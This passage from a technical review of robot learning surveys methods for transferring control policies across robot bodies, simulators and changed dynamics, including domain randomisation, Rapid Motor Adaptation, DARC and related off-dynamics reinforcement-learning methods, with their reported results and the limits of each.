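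Zhang and colleagues found a similar drop in performance on physical robots. They fine-tuned a pre-trained VLA model either on data from each of three robots separately or on one pool of data from all three plus two simulated datasets. Over 12 tasks with 20 trials each, ordinary supervised training averaged 60.8% with the separate models and 50.0% with the pooled one.

The researchers attribute the pooled model's loss in performance to conflicts between embodiments, but every model had the same budget of 60,000 training steps. The pooled model divided its steps among five sources, so it trained less on each robot. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of less training from the effect of conflicts.

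Their remedy, posterior-transition reweighting, changes how much each recorded stretch of actions counts. A separate network receives the situation and the actions, then has to pick out an encoded image of what happened next from a pool of $N$ candidates, most of them taken from other recordings. If it gives the true outcome probability $\hat{p}$, the score and the training weight are

$$T = \log\frac{\hat{p}}{1/N}, \qquad w = \mathrm{clip}\big(e^{T/\beta},\ 0.25,\ 4\big).$$

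With 100 candidates and $\beta = 1.5$, a network that does no better than chance gives the true outcome a probability of 0.01, so $T = 0$ and the weight is 1. A probability of 0.5 would give a weight of 13.6, which the clip reduces to 4, and a probability of 0.002 gives a weight of 0.34. The rationale is that a decisive grasp has a recognisable result, while the scene left by a hovering arm could have followed from almost any action. The method needs no rewards, and it can give more weight to recordings from another robot when their outcomes are clear.

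| Training | Separate models | One pooled model | Change from pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training | 60.8% | 50.0% | −10.8 points |
| With reweighting | 67.1% | 63.8% | −3.3 points |

Reweighting improved the pooled model by 13.8 points and removed most of the performance loss from pooling. The separate models with reweighting still did best, but their 3.3-point lead is well within the noise of 240 trials. On tasks with several steps, the pooled model did slightly better than the separate ones (65.0% versus 61.7%), a difference of two trials in 60.

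The score does not distinguish a recognisable success from an equally recognisable mistake, such as knocking a cup off the counter. Zhang and colleagues showed that reweighting reduces the damage from noisy actions, shortened recordings and wrong instructions. With all three in the LIBERO training data, success fell by 6.8 points with reweighting and 12.9 without it. But none of these corruptions resembles this kind of mistake, so a data pool with many such mistakes may still need the quality labels that π0.7 uses.

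### How unfamiliar is an unseen robot?

Ai, Christensen and Su argue that calling a robot "unseen" is a poor indication of how hard the transfer was. For example, the two Franka arms would count as the same robot in almost any dataset, and comparing their body plans would give a distance of zero, yet success fell from 98% on one to 18% on the other. By contrast, the π models controlled a robot well enough to set a table, even though it looked quite different from some of the robots that had supplied the data.

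Prior experience with the target robot matters as much as the robot's shape. π0.7 had no training data of the UR5e folding shirts, but it did have data on how those arms look and respond, so it had to combine a known task with a known robot. A robot that appears nowhere in the training data is a harder test, because the policy must also learn what its commands do. Lee and colleagues call their cloth result zero-shot, although the linear model needed a minute of movement data from the target arm, which raised the score from 0% to 92%.

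Ai, Christensen and Su want studies to state how the target robot differs from the training robots, which control interface it uses, and what information or practice the policy gets beforehand. They also want tests to distinguish a robot that can repeat the same hand motion from one that needs a new strategy. By that standard, a Franka that replaces a UR5 to sweep a cloth can repeat the same motion, but a single arm that replaces two to bag a shirt needs a new strategy.

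Training a policy on more bodies should make a new robot less different from those it has already seen. Existing datasets typically cover on the order of a hundred bodies. Ai, Christensen and Su cite earlier work on simulated walking in which adding new bodies improved generalisation more than adding data from the same ones. They also cite two companies' reports on their own systems. Generalist AI reports that training with many kinds of hand helped its policies adapt to new hands and tools, and Dyna Robotics reports that more pre-training on human video improved performance after fine-tuning on a robot. Simulation could supply thousands more bodies and vary one property at a time, which would show whether a policy fails because an arm is longer, heavier or slower to respond.

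## Training across randomised simulators and inferring the environment

Friction, mass and motor strength are as easy to change in a simulator as the shape of a robot. Domain randomisation trains a policy in many such variants at once, in the hope that the real robot will behave like one of them. It needs no data from the target, apart from any measurements used to build the simulator.

### A new simulator for every episode

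Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a policy in simulation to push a puck across a table, then ran it on a physical arm without further training. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose which parameters to vary. Peng and colleagues varied 95, including the mass of each part of the arm, the damping of each joint, the puck's friction and the height of the table.
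2. Choose a range for each parameter and a distribution over it.
3. At the start of each episode, draw a set of values $\mu$ from the distribution $\rho$ and keep it until the episode ends. (Sensor noise and the delay between actions changed at every step.)
4. Train the policy to maximise its average return over the draws:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\,\mu}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\Big].$$

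Only the critic received $\mu$ as an extra input, because the simulator can supply it and the critic is not used after training. The policy has to run on a physical arm, where values such as the puck's friction are unavailable.

The method assumes that the target environment behaves like a simulator whose parameters were drawn from the randomised ranges. Engineers usually calibrate the simulator first, so that the ranges only need to cover the remaining error. They apply the same idea to camera images by randomising textures and lighting.

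### One stride for two floors

Wide randomisation ranges are more likely to include the target environment, but they can lower performance everywhere. Suppose a walking robot does best with 20 cm strides on a slippery floor and 40 cm strides on a rough one. The reward for a stride of $x$ cm is $1-\big((x-b)/20\big)^2$, where $b$ is the best stride for that floor. If the two floors are equally common and the policy has no memory or floor sensor, 30 cm strides give the highest average reward, 0.75 on either floor. A policy that receives the floor type as an input earns 1 on both.

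If the range is wider, with a best stride of 10 cm on ice and 50 cm on carpet, the compromise is still 30 cm, but it scores 0 on both floors. Doubling the range quadruples the loss. This is consistent with the simulated walker doing worse under normal conditions after training with varied physics.

With memory, the robot can avoid most of the loss by taking one 30 cm step, measuring how far its foot slipped, and using the right stride from then on. Over 100 steps on the original two floors, it loses 0.25 in total, compared with 25 for the policy without memory.

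### What memory can guarantee

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) turned this intuition into a theorem in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. They consider $M$ possible simulators, one of which matches the real environment, and tasks of $H$ steps with a reward of at most 1 per step. They assume that training finds the policy $\pi_{\text{DR}}$ with the highest average return among all policies that can use the full history. The gap of $\pi_{\text{DR}}$ in an environment is the return of the best policy for that environment minus the return of $\pi_{\text{DR}}$.

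The difficulty is that nobody knows what $\pi_{\text{DR}}$ actually does. Chen and colleagues get around this by comparing it with a strategy $\hat\pi$ that they design by hand, whose gap is at most $C$ in every environment:

$$\text{gap}(\pi_{\text{DR}}, \mathcal{M}^*) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{M}\text{gap}(\pi_{\text{DR}}, \mathcal{M}_i) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{M}\text{gap}(\hat\pi, \mathcal{M}_i) \;\le\; MC.$$

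The first inequality holds because the real environment $\mathcal{M}^*$ is one of the $M$ environments and no gap is negative. The second holds because the policy with the highest average return also has the lowest average gap.

If every pair of environments differs clearly in the outcome of at least one action, $\hat\pi$ can try those actions, rule out environments until one is left, and then follow the best policy for it. The gap then grows only as a power of $\log H$. If some environments are nearly alike, $\hat\pi$ may never tell them apart, and the gap grows roughly as $\sqrt{H}$. The gap for a task 100 times as long is then about 10 times as large, so the average gap per step still shrinks. For a policy without memory, the worst-case gap is proportional to $H$, as with the 30 cm strides.

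The theorem also requires that the robot can get from any state to any other in a limited expected time, so no mistake is permanent. When the parameters vary continuously, the bound is divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real environment. With independent, uniform draws, doubling the width of ten ranges makes that probability about a thousand times smaller. The actual loss need not grow nearly as fast, but wider ranges still hurt performance, even for a policy with memory. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) also criticises how the bound grows with the number of simulators, and favours fitting the distribution to real data.

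Maximising an average can also stop a policy from gathering information, even when nothing is wrong with its memory. Chen and colleagues construct a case with a safe action that always earns 0.5 and a second action that earns less than 0.25 in every environment except one, where it earns 1. With 100 steps and 405 environments, trying the second action once gives up about 0.25 or more in reward on average. The gain from trying it, averaged over all environments, is at most $100 \times 0.5/405$, or about 0.12. The policy with the highest average reward therefore never tries the second action, and it misses half of the possible reward if the rare environment is the real one.

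### Ranges that grow with the policy

Someone still has to choose the range for each simulator parameter. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI automated this choice in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. In their method, automatic domain randomisation, every range starts as a single calibrated value. From time to time, the algorithm sets one parameter to the lower or upper end of its range, draws the others from their ranges and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough results for that end, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, it moves that end outwards by a fixed step, and if the average is below a lower threshold, it moves the end back in.

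The cleanest test used a simpler task, in which the robot hand turned a block to a series of target orientations. A trial ended after 50 successes, or when the hand dropped the block or ran out of time. The simulated trials used manually set randomisation ranges. Each policy also had ten trials on the robot.

| Policy | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, 13.8 days of training | 42.5 | 2.7 |
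| Automatic ranges, after 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic ranges, after 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic ranges, after 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longest run at larger scale | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The two policies with 13.8 days of training differ only in their ranges, and their simulated scores did not predict which would work on the robot. The other rows combine wider ranges with more training. The hand-set ranges had worked when OpenAI tuned them to an earlier version of its hardware. The policy from that project averaged 18.8 successes then, but only 4.0 when the team reran it on the newer setup.

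For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software worked out the moves and the hand only had to carry them out. With sensors inside the cube to measure the angles of its faces, the best policy completed half of a full scramble in six of ten trials and all of it in two. When it used cameras alone, it completed half in two trials and never finished.

Akkaya and colleagues checked whether the policy's recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, stored information about the physics. In simulation, the first turn of the whole cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. Erasing the memory mid-trial slowed the policy again, but by much less than at the start, so some of the early delay must come from the cube's awkward starting position. They also trained a small separate network to predict from the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than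 average. Its accuracy began close to chance and soon exceeded 80%. For the cube's mass, accuracy reached only 50–60%, perhaps because mass matters less when turning a cube slowly.

### Half a second of walking

A recurrent policy has to learn from reward alone that the physics varies and that the variation can be inferred from its recent history. Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), introduced by Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), splits this into two easier problems. They used the Unitree A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot.

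In the first phase, the policy has access to the truth. A vector $e_t$ of 17 numbers describes the load and its position, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. An encoder $\mu$ (here a network, not a set of parameters) compresses it to eight numbers, and reinforcement learning trains the encoder and policy together:

$$z_t = \mu(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, z_t),$$

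where $x_t$ is what the robot senses about its own body. In the second phase, another network $\phi$ learns to estimate $z_t$ from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

$$\hat z_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\, a_{t-50:t-1}), \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert \hat z_t - z_t\rVert^2.$$

The second phase is supervised learning, since the simulator provides the correct target at every step. Kumar and colleagues collected the training data by letting the robot walk using its own estimates $\hat z_t$, including their errors. Histories from a robot with perfect information would have contained only smooth walking. DAgger fills the same gap in the training data for cloned policies.

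In simulated tests with somewhat wider parameter ranges than in training, RMA succeeded in 73.5% of trials. Plain randomisation reached 62.4%, and the policy with the true $z_t$ reached 76.2%, so using half a second of history recovered about four fifths of the difference. Estimating the physical parameters gave only 56.5%. A heavy load and weak motors can both make a leg accelerate slowly, so it may be impossible to estimate them separately from the history. The encoding only needs to preserve information that affects which action is right.

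The physical A1 walked over sand, mud and tall grass without a failure, and crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. It also carried up to 12 kg with a high success rate, although it had trained with loads of only up to 6 kg. Each indoor test had only five trials. The robot had no camera, and Kumar and colleagues blame this for some of its falls on stairs.

### Encodings learned from what happens

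RMA's encoding depends on a list of parameters that an engineer wrote down. Xu and colleagues train the encoder on outcomes instead. It reads a window of recent states and actions and outputs a vector $z$, from which a second network must predict the next state. A further loss compares windows with one another. If windows $i$ and $j$ come from the same simulator draw, it is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\lambda)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\lambda)},$$

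where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and $\lambda$ is a constant. The loss falls as $z_i$ moves closer to $z_j$ and away from windows with other dynamics. Training needs to know which windows share their physics, but not what the physics is.

Xu and colleagues prove that this loss limits the encoder's sensitivity to changes in the history, and with it their bound on the shortfall in the target, or regret, provided that histories from different environments overlap enough. They then tested four simulated robots with masses or damping outside the training conditions. Each cell gives the return at the ordinary value, then at the changed one:

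| Robot and change | Randomisation only | RMA | Learned encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 2× mass | 3,011 → 809 | 3,102 → 563 | 3,434 → 1,349 |
| Walker2d, 2.2× damping | 4,696 → 4,651 | 4,139 → 4,096 | 5,320 → 5,349 |
| HalfCheetah, 2× mass | 5,753 → 3,705 | 9,281 → 5,615 | 8,022 → 5,284 |
| Ant, 2.2× damping | 3,909 → 4,228 | 1,033 → 666 | 4,804 → 4,789 |

The learned encoding has the best score after the change on three of the four robots, but it already had much of that lead before the change. The extra damping barely affected Walker2d under any method, and RMA was already doing badly on Ant. The Hopper is the most convincing case, because the learned encoding kept 39% of its return and RMA kept 18%. Even so, an RMA policy given the true parameters scored 2,747 at double mass, so much about the environment was still left to infer.

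On HalfCheetah, RMA did better before and after the change. Xu and colleagues suspect that a smooth encoding dampens the quick, forceful reactions that this robot needs to run fast.

The regret bound explains only part of the result. Limiting the encoder's sensitivity directly, by rescaling its weights, gave the Ant a return of 2,612 at 2.2× damping instead of 4,789. Low sensitivity is evidently not enough, and the encoder also has to produce distinct encodings for different dynamics.

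### The same command under another controller

For robot arms, the stiffness of the low-level controller is also a hidden variable. A simple controller acts like a spring, pulling the joint from its position $q$ towards the commanded position $q_d$ with torque $K(q_d - q)$, where $K$ is the stiffness. With a higher $K$, the arm follows commands more closely and pushes harder against anything in its way instead of yielding.

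The linear model in SPACE corrects how far each command moves an arm. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026), in *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation*, argue that a new controller can also require a new strategy. With a soft controller, a person plugging in a USB connector presses it against the port and slides it around until it drops in. A stiff arm that copies this will jam the connector, so it has to line the connector up first. In their whiteboard-wiping tests at low stiffness, pressing into the board worked in 80–90% of trials, while carefully tracing its surface worked in 15–25%. At high stiffness, tracing worked better.

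The policy, built on π0.5, receives three recordings made with the controller it is about to use. Each contains camera images, commands and the resulting motion. An encoder condenses the recordings into a fixed number of vectors, which the policy takes as extra input, with its weights unchanged. The recordings can show a different task, so the method needs no data from the target task.

Yang and colleagues trained on 2,880 demonstrations covering four tasks, six types of controller and four settings of each. They then tested tasks with controllers for which the training data contained no demonstrations of that task:

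| Information about the controller | Success |
|---|---|
| Its name and settings | 12% |
| A model of its response, fitted to recorded motion | 27% |
| Recordings of another task | 50% |
| Recordings of the same task | 75% |

The success rate was 50.3% on controller types absent from training, compared with 17.5% for a policy trained on the pooled data without any of this information. On unseen stiffness and damping settings, it was 52%, compared with 28.5%.

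The recordings come from an expert who had already adapted to the controller, so the policy can learn the expert's strategy from them as well as how the arm responds. Recordings of the arm moving freely through the air were much less useful than recordings with contact (30% against 50%). Yang and colleagues also converted old demonstrations to new controllers by calculation. For example, if $K$ doubles, a command half as far past the surface presses equally hard. Training on the converted demonstrations without the recordings gave 15%, slightly worse than simple pooling, because they still contained the old strategies.

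All of this evidence comes from one type of arm in one laboratory, and 50% is far too low for a dependable robot. Still, the result shows that a policy can infer useful information about its controller that a list of settings does not include.

### Finding out too late

A policy that infers its environment from experience must act before it has any, and those first actions may cause permanent failure. Chen and colleagues prove that randomisation can fail completely when a mistake cannot be undone. In their example, the robot starts with $M$ choices, only one of which leads to any reward, and it can never go back. The simulators differ only in which choice is right. No observation distinguishes them beforehand, so the best policy picks at random and is wrong with probability $1-1/M$. Memory does not help, because the history contains information about the right choice only after the robot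 has chosen.

In the Rubik's cube simulations, the hand was most likely to fail during the first few turns, before its memory held much information about the cube. A household robot may drop a cup on the first lift for the same reason. More training in simulation would not supply the missing observation, but a sensor might. A camera can show oil on the floor before the robot steps on it, whereas a robot that senses only its own joints has to slip first.

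### Too narrow or too careful

In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) show the trade-off in choosing a randomisation range for a 19 kg two-legged robot with point feet. They tested policies in a second simulator, once with a 15 kg load and once on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25.

Dai and colleagues trained one policy on a narrow range, with loads up to 3 kg and friction of at least 0.4, which included neither the test load nor the slippery floor. It completed 3% of the walking commands with the load and 54% on the slippery floor. A second policy trained on a wide range that included both, with loads up to 20 kg and friction down to 0.05, and learned to walk on its knees. This kept the robot stable across the whole range, but the researchers wanted upright walking and scored it as 0%. Crawling was a rational solution because the objective rewards average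 performance over all the sampled simulators, and standing up is dangerous in many of them.

RMA, trained on the same wide range, did much better, with 70% under load and 95% on the slippery floor. The 70% figure varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 26 points over three training runs. RMA remained somewhat cautious. Under load, its error in following the commanded speed was 0.44 m/s and it used 134 watts. A policy that Dai and colleagues had adapted to that load with target data had an error of 0.24 m/s and used 88 watts. On the slippery floor, the two policies followed commands about equally well.

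A policy can succeed on a target outside its training range. The A1, for example, carried twice its maximum training load. Four legs probably leave more room for error than two point feet, but both results would have been hard to predict from the training ranges alone.

### Effects missing from the simulator

A policy can sometimes cope with an effect its simulator cannot reproduce, whatever ranges its parameters are given. The A1 robot walked across a foam mattress although its simulator contained only rigid ground. One likely reason is that different causes can have similar effects. Xu and colleagues trained an encoder with varied mass and fixed damping, and it still arranged unseen damping values in order, because more mass and more damping both make a limb harder to move. This stopped working when the new effect was much stronger than anything in training.

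Akkaya and colleagues tried to cover unknown effects by having randomly generated networks disturb the simulation. They did not compare the final system with and without these disturbances on the robot, so the disturbances' contribution is unclear.

When Xu and colleagues disabled a motor partway through an episode, returns fell sharply under every method, even allowing for their counting only the reward after the failure. On Walker2d, the learned encoding scored 952, randomisation alone 739 and RMA 292. On Ant, randomisation alone did best, with 1,533 against 1,003 for the learned encoding and 72 for RMA. RMA's second network had learned to match every history to some combination of mass, friction, damping and motor strength from its training ranges, and none of those combinations describes a robot with a dead joint. Its estimates were therefore wrong, a source of error that a policy making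 no such estimate avoids.

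## Adapting to changed dynamics with little target data

Domain randomisation prepares a policy for many possible targets because it uses no data from the real one. A team that can record even a few minutes of data in the target environment can adapt the policy specifically to it.

In the usual version of this problem, the source and target have the same states, actions, rewards and starting states, and differ only in their dynamics. Source data are plentiful, but target data are too scarce to train a good policy on their own. The methods differ mainly in how they handle a source transition that would be unlikely in the target. Some lower its reward, discard it or rewrite it, while others change the simulator that produced it.

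### Correcting the reward

Eysenbach and colleagues' method, DARC ("domain adaptation with rewards from classifiers"), adjusts the rewards in the source environment so that the robot's experience there comes to resemble experience from the target environment.

The derivation starts with the trajectories $\tau$ (sequences of states and actions) that would be desirable in the target. A trajectory should be likely if the target's dynamics make it likely and if it earns a high reward:

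$$p(\tau) \propto p_1(s_1)\prod_t T_{\text{tgt}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\exp\Big(\sum_t r_t\Big).$$

Practising in the source with policy $\pi$ produces a different distribution:

$$q(\tau) = p_1(s_1)\prod_t T_{\text{src}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

DARC trains the policy to bring $q$ close to $p$ by minimising the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log q - \log p$ over the practice trajectories. The starting-state terms cancel, leaving

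$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = -\,\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_t \big(r_t + \Delta r_t - \log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\Big] + \text{constant},$$

$$\Delta r_t = \log\frac{T_{\text{tgt}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{T_{\text{src}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}.$$

The term $-\log\pi$ rewards varied actions. Standard algorithms such as soft actor-critic (SAC) already include it, so the only new part is the correction $\Delta r$. This correction lowers the reward for transitions that are less likely in the target environment than in the source, and leaves it unchanged for transitions that are equally likely in both.

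### Two classifiers

Nobody can write down these probabilities for a real robot, but DARC needs only their ratio. One classifier receives $(s, a, s')$ and estimates the probability $C$ that the transition came from the target. Another receives only $(s, a)$ and estimates the same probability, $c$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{C}{1-C} = \frac{T_{\text{tgt}}(s'\mid s,a)}{T_{\text{src}}(s'\mid s,a)}\cdot\frac{c}{1-c}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta r = \log\frac{C}{1-C}-\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

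Suppose the arm swings a cup quickly and the cup stays in the gripper. Without the next state, the classifier gives the target a probability of 0.5. Adding the next state lowers this to 0.1, because cups in the real kitchen usually slip. The correction is $\log(0.1/0.9) - \log(0.5/0.5) = \log(1/9)$, or about −2.2. If the arm receives a reward of 1 for each racked cup, the penalty for this swing is larger than the reward for racking two cups.

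The second classifier keeps the correction from penalizing a swing that is rare in the target data only because the robot seldom tried it there. If this classifier had also output 0.1, the correction would be zero. DARC did considerably worse without the second classifier.

The full algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Run the policy in the source and store the transitions.
2. For every ten source transitions, collect one in the target and store it separately.
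3. Train both classifiers on batches from the two stores, with random noise added to the inputs so that they do not memorise the few target transitions.
4. Add $\Delta r$ to the rewards of the source transitions.
5. Update the policy on these source transitions.

The target data train only the classifiers, never the policy.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested DARC on a simulated arm, a two-legged "half cheetah" and a four-legged "ant", each with a joint that worked in the source and was broken in the target. In a fourth task, an obstacle blocked the cheetah only in the target. On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or beat the final performance of ordinary reinforcement learning in the target, with a fifth to a tenth of the target experience. Fine-tuning the source policy did as well as DARC on the arm and on the cheetah with the broken joint.

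For the arm, they also left the correction out for the first 100,000 steps and recorded what it would have been. This value fell steadily as the policy learned to rely on the joint that would be broken in the target. Once they switched the correction on, it rose, reaching zero after about a million steps, so the policy's transitions could no longer be identified as coming from the source.

In another experiment, a simulated humanoid received no task reward. Source episodes always lasted 300 steps, while target episodes ended when the robot fell. DARC learned to stay upright for nearly the whole episode, because episodes could continue after a fall only in the source.

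### What the guarantee requires

DARC relies on the support condition, which in symbols is

$$T_{\text{tgt}}(s'\mid s,a) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; T_{\text{src}}(s'\mid s,a) > 0.$$

The simulator can allow transitions that are impossible in the real environment. If a simulated gripper can pass through the side of the rack, DARC heavily penalizes that move and the policy learns to go around. But suppose the real rack has a spring that pulls cups into place, and the simulator has no spring. The correction for being pulled in would be infinitely positive, but the policy never receives it because the transition never occurs in the simulator.

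The condition also fails almost everywhere if the simulator is deterministic and slightly wrong, because its outcomes then almost never match the real ones. Eysenbach and colleagues call this DARC's main limitation and suggest adding noise to the simulator or using several simulators.

Their theorem needs one more assumption, that the target's best policy $\pi^*$ also does well in the source. With $J$ for the expected return and $R_{\max}$ for the largest return of any trajectory (including the bonus for varied actions), they assume

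$$\big|J_{\text{src}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{tgt}}(\pi^*)\big| \le 2R_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$$

and prove, again counting the bonus in the return, that

$$J_{\text{tgt}}(\pi_{\text{DARC}}) \ge J_{\text{tgt}}(\pi^*) - 4R_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon/2}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.02$, the return of the target's best policy may change by up to 20% of $R_{\max}$ when it is run in the source, and DARC's policy may fall short of that best policy's return in the target by up to 40% of $R_{\max}$. The theorem assumes the correction is exact, so classifier errors can add to this shortfall.

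The swinging arm shows what happens when the assumption fails. Suppose a fast swing keeps hold of the cup 90% of the time in the simulator but only 10% in the kitchen. The correction is −2.2 when the cup stays and +2.2 when it slips, so in the simulator it averages $0.9 \times (-2.2) + 0.1 \times 2.2$, or about −1.8. If the two probabilities are swapped, so that the swing usually fails in the simulator and usually works in the kitchen, the average is still about −1.8. In general, the average correction equals $-\mathrm{KL}(T_{\text{src}}\,\|\,T_{\text{tgt}})$, which is never positive. DARC therefore steers the policy away from actions whose outcomes differ between the two environments, even when the difference would help.

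Violating the support condition does less harm if good behaviour doesn't depend on the transitions missing from the source. The cheetah could bounce off its obstacle only in the target, which violates the condition. DARC still succeeded because the robot could run the other way.

*Policy Learning for Off-Dynamics RL with Deficient Support* (Le Pham Van, Tran and Gupta, 2024) tests the effect of missing support by adding random noise to the next states of four simulated robots. The source and target noise came from ranges that overlapped only partly. As the overlap shrank, returns dropped sharply both for DARC and for importance weighting, which leaves the reward unchanged and weights each source transition by $T_{\text{tgt}}/T_{\text{src}}$.

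Their own method, DADS, first samples source transitions in proportion to $(T_{\text{tgt}}/T_{\text{src}})^{1/(1+\mu)}$. With $\mu = 1$, the swing with a ratio of 1/9 gets a weight of 1/3. Sampling cannot create transitions that the source lacks, so DADS also blends a source transition $x$ with a target transition $y$, including their states, actions and rewards, into $\lambda x + (1-\lambda)y$. A blend may be physically impossible, such as a cup hanging halfway between the gripper and the floor. This problem is limited because about two thirds of the $\lambda$ values lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1, which keeps those blends close to a real transition. Finally, DADS corrects the rewards as DARC does.

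DADS beat fine-tuning in nine of 12 settings. The three exceptions were all on the half cheetah, perhaps because its episodes never end early because of a fall, so behavior learned in the source environment does less harm there. Added noise is also a mild form of missing support, because the unsupported next states are just beyond the supported ones. Blending would probably help much less if a wall had been moved.

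### Deciding which source data to keep

DARC's classifiers respond to any difference between next states, including differences that do not affect the task. If real cups always come to rest a centimetre to the left of simulated ones, a classifier can distinguish them perfectly, even though the real cups may be just as easy to rack.

Value-guided filtering, from *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering*, compares values instead. It trains a dynamics model on the target data and uses it to predict where a source state and action would have led in the target. The values of the predicted next states form a distribution. If the value of the actual source next state is likely under that distribution, the algorithm uses the transition to train the policy. Otherwise it discards the transition. This keeps transitions where the cup ends up a centimetre to the left but removes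 those where it should have slipped. The method's weak point is the dynamics model, which is trained on very little data.

PAR compares learned representations of source and target transitions, without predicting next states, and lowers the reward when they do not match. *DADIFF* (Chen, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026) points out that PAR's theory assumes a one-to-one mapping between state-action pairs and representations, an assumption that can fail when the dynamics are random.

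DADIFF measures the mismatch with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. The network trains on target transitions, where it learns to estimate the noise that someone has added to a next state, given the state and action before it. For a source transition, the algorithm adds noise $\varepsilon$ to $s'$ at $K$ different strengths and sums the network's errors:

$$d(s,a,s') = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\big\lVert \varepsilon - \hat\varepsilon_{\text{tgt}}(s'_k, s, a, k)\big\rVert^2,$$

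where $s'_k$ is the noisy next state and $w_k$ a fixed weight. A next state that would be normal in the target gives a small $d$. The algorithm can then either subtract a multiple of $d$ from the reward or keep only the transitions with the lowest values.

On three of 16 tasks, methods that lowered rewards did badly while filtering did well. Chen and colleagues examined the remaining rewards in two such tasks and found more low ones in the filtered data. They suspect that the policy needs these poor outcomes to learn what to avoid.

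A further test of randomness added noise to the actions of a simulated walker with a damaged foot. At the highest noise level, DADIFF's return fell by 6% and PAR's by 45%. But at a lower level, DADIFF's return fell by 17% and PAR's by only 4%, so the evidence that DADIFF copes better with random dynamics is mixed.

A mismatch may also affect only part of an environment, such as a wet floor beside the sink. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Yang and Xu, 2026) introduces LoDADA, which estimates the mismatch region by region. It sorts the target's next states into clusters, typically 30 or 50, and assigns each source transition to the nearest one. A separate classifier in each cluster estimates how much the dynamics differ there. LoDADA keeps 90% of the source transitions in the clusters that match best, 80% in the middle group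 and 70% in the worst, and gives more weight in training to transitions that fit the target. Because it keeps some data from every region, the policy still has experience of the floor beside the sink. A term in the loss also keeps the policy close to the actions in the target data.

### Rewriting the actions

Filtering wastes source transitions that could have happened in the target environment with a different action. Suppose a grip force of 5 newtons lifts a cup in the simulator, but the real cups are heavier and need 8. The simulated movement from table to air is still useful once the recorded force is changed from 5 newtons to 8.

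Yan and colleagues do this with an inverse model trained on the target data, which takes a state and the next state and predicts the action between them. For a source transition $(s, a, r, s')$ it supplies a new action $\hat a = f_{\text{inv}}(s, s')$. The reward may depend on the action, so they adjust it as well, using the slope of a learned reward model:

$$\hat r = r + \alpha\,\nabla_a r(s,a)^{\top}(\hat a - a),$$

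with $\alpha = 0.5$. Because the inverse model learns from only 5,000 transitions, some corrections are bad. A forward model, also trained on the target data, therefore predicts the next state from each version of the action. The algorithm accepts the new action if its squared prediction error is below $\lambda$ times the error for the old one, and otherwise keeps the original transition.

Yan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 or 5 depending on the task. At 5, the check accepts corrections that score considerably worse than the original under the forward model, although the paper describes it as accepting only clear improvements. The inverse model is evidently useful, since results were poor without any corrections.

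The method also assumes that some action in the target environment leads from $s$ to $s'$. This is reasonable for a heavier cup, but if a joint can no longer bend far enough, no relabelled action will reach $s'$.

### What a common benchmark found

Researchers often tested such methods in environments they had built themselves, which made results hard to compare. *ODRL* provides a shared set of simulated tasks. Some tasks use four walking or running robots and change friction or gravity to 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times the source level, restrict the range of the robots' joints, or resize their limbs. Others send the ant robot through mazes with new layouts, or give a robotic hand stiffer joints or shorter fingers. A score of 0 matches random actions in the target environment, and 100 matches an expert trained there.

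In the main experiments, each method could take 1 million steps in the source and 100,000 in the target. The benchmark compared DARC, value-guided filtering, PAR, importance weighting, fine-tuning, and SAC trained on the pooled data with no correction.

No method did best on every robot. PAR did best on the walking and running robots but failed with the hand, where its value estimates often became far too high. Only DARC and importance weighting did comparatively well with the hand. Value-guided filtering roughly matched PAR on the walking and running robots and also did poorly with the hand, possibly because a hand's dynamics are hard to model.

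Pooling the data without correction was often competitive. The dynamics shifts may still have caused harm, because the 100,000 target steps allowed the value estimates to partly adjust to the new dynamics. Fine-tuning often did poorly when gravity or limb size changed.

None of the methods achieved meaningful returns in the new mazes. The ant gets a reward only on reaching the goal, and its observations do not show the walls. A new layout can also violate the support condition by having a corridor where the source maze had a wall.

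The size of the shift predicted difficulty poorly. For example, almost every method did well on the ant with severely restricted ankles. Expert recordings from the source did not reliably lead to better results than mediocre ones.

Performance in the source was also a poor guide to performance in the target. On the ant with changed friction, value-guided filtering did well in the target and badly in the source, while DARC and importance weighting did the reverse. A team therefore cannot choose between policies by testing them in its simulator, and every test in the target uses up some of the scarce data.

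### Gains in 2026

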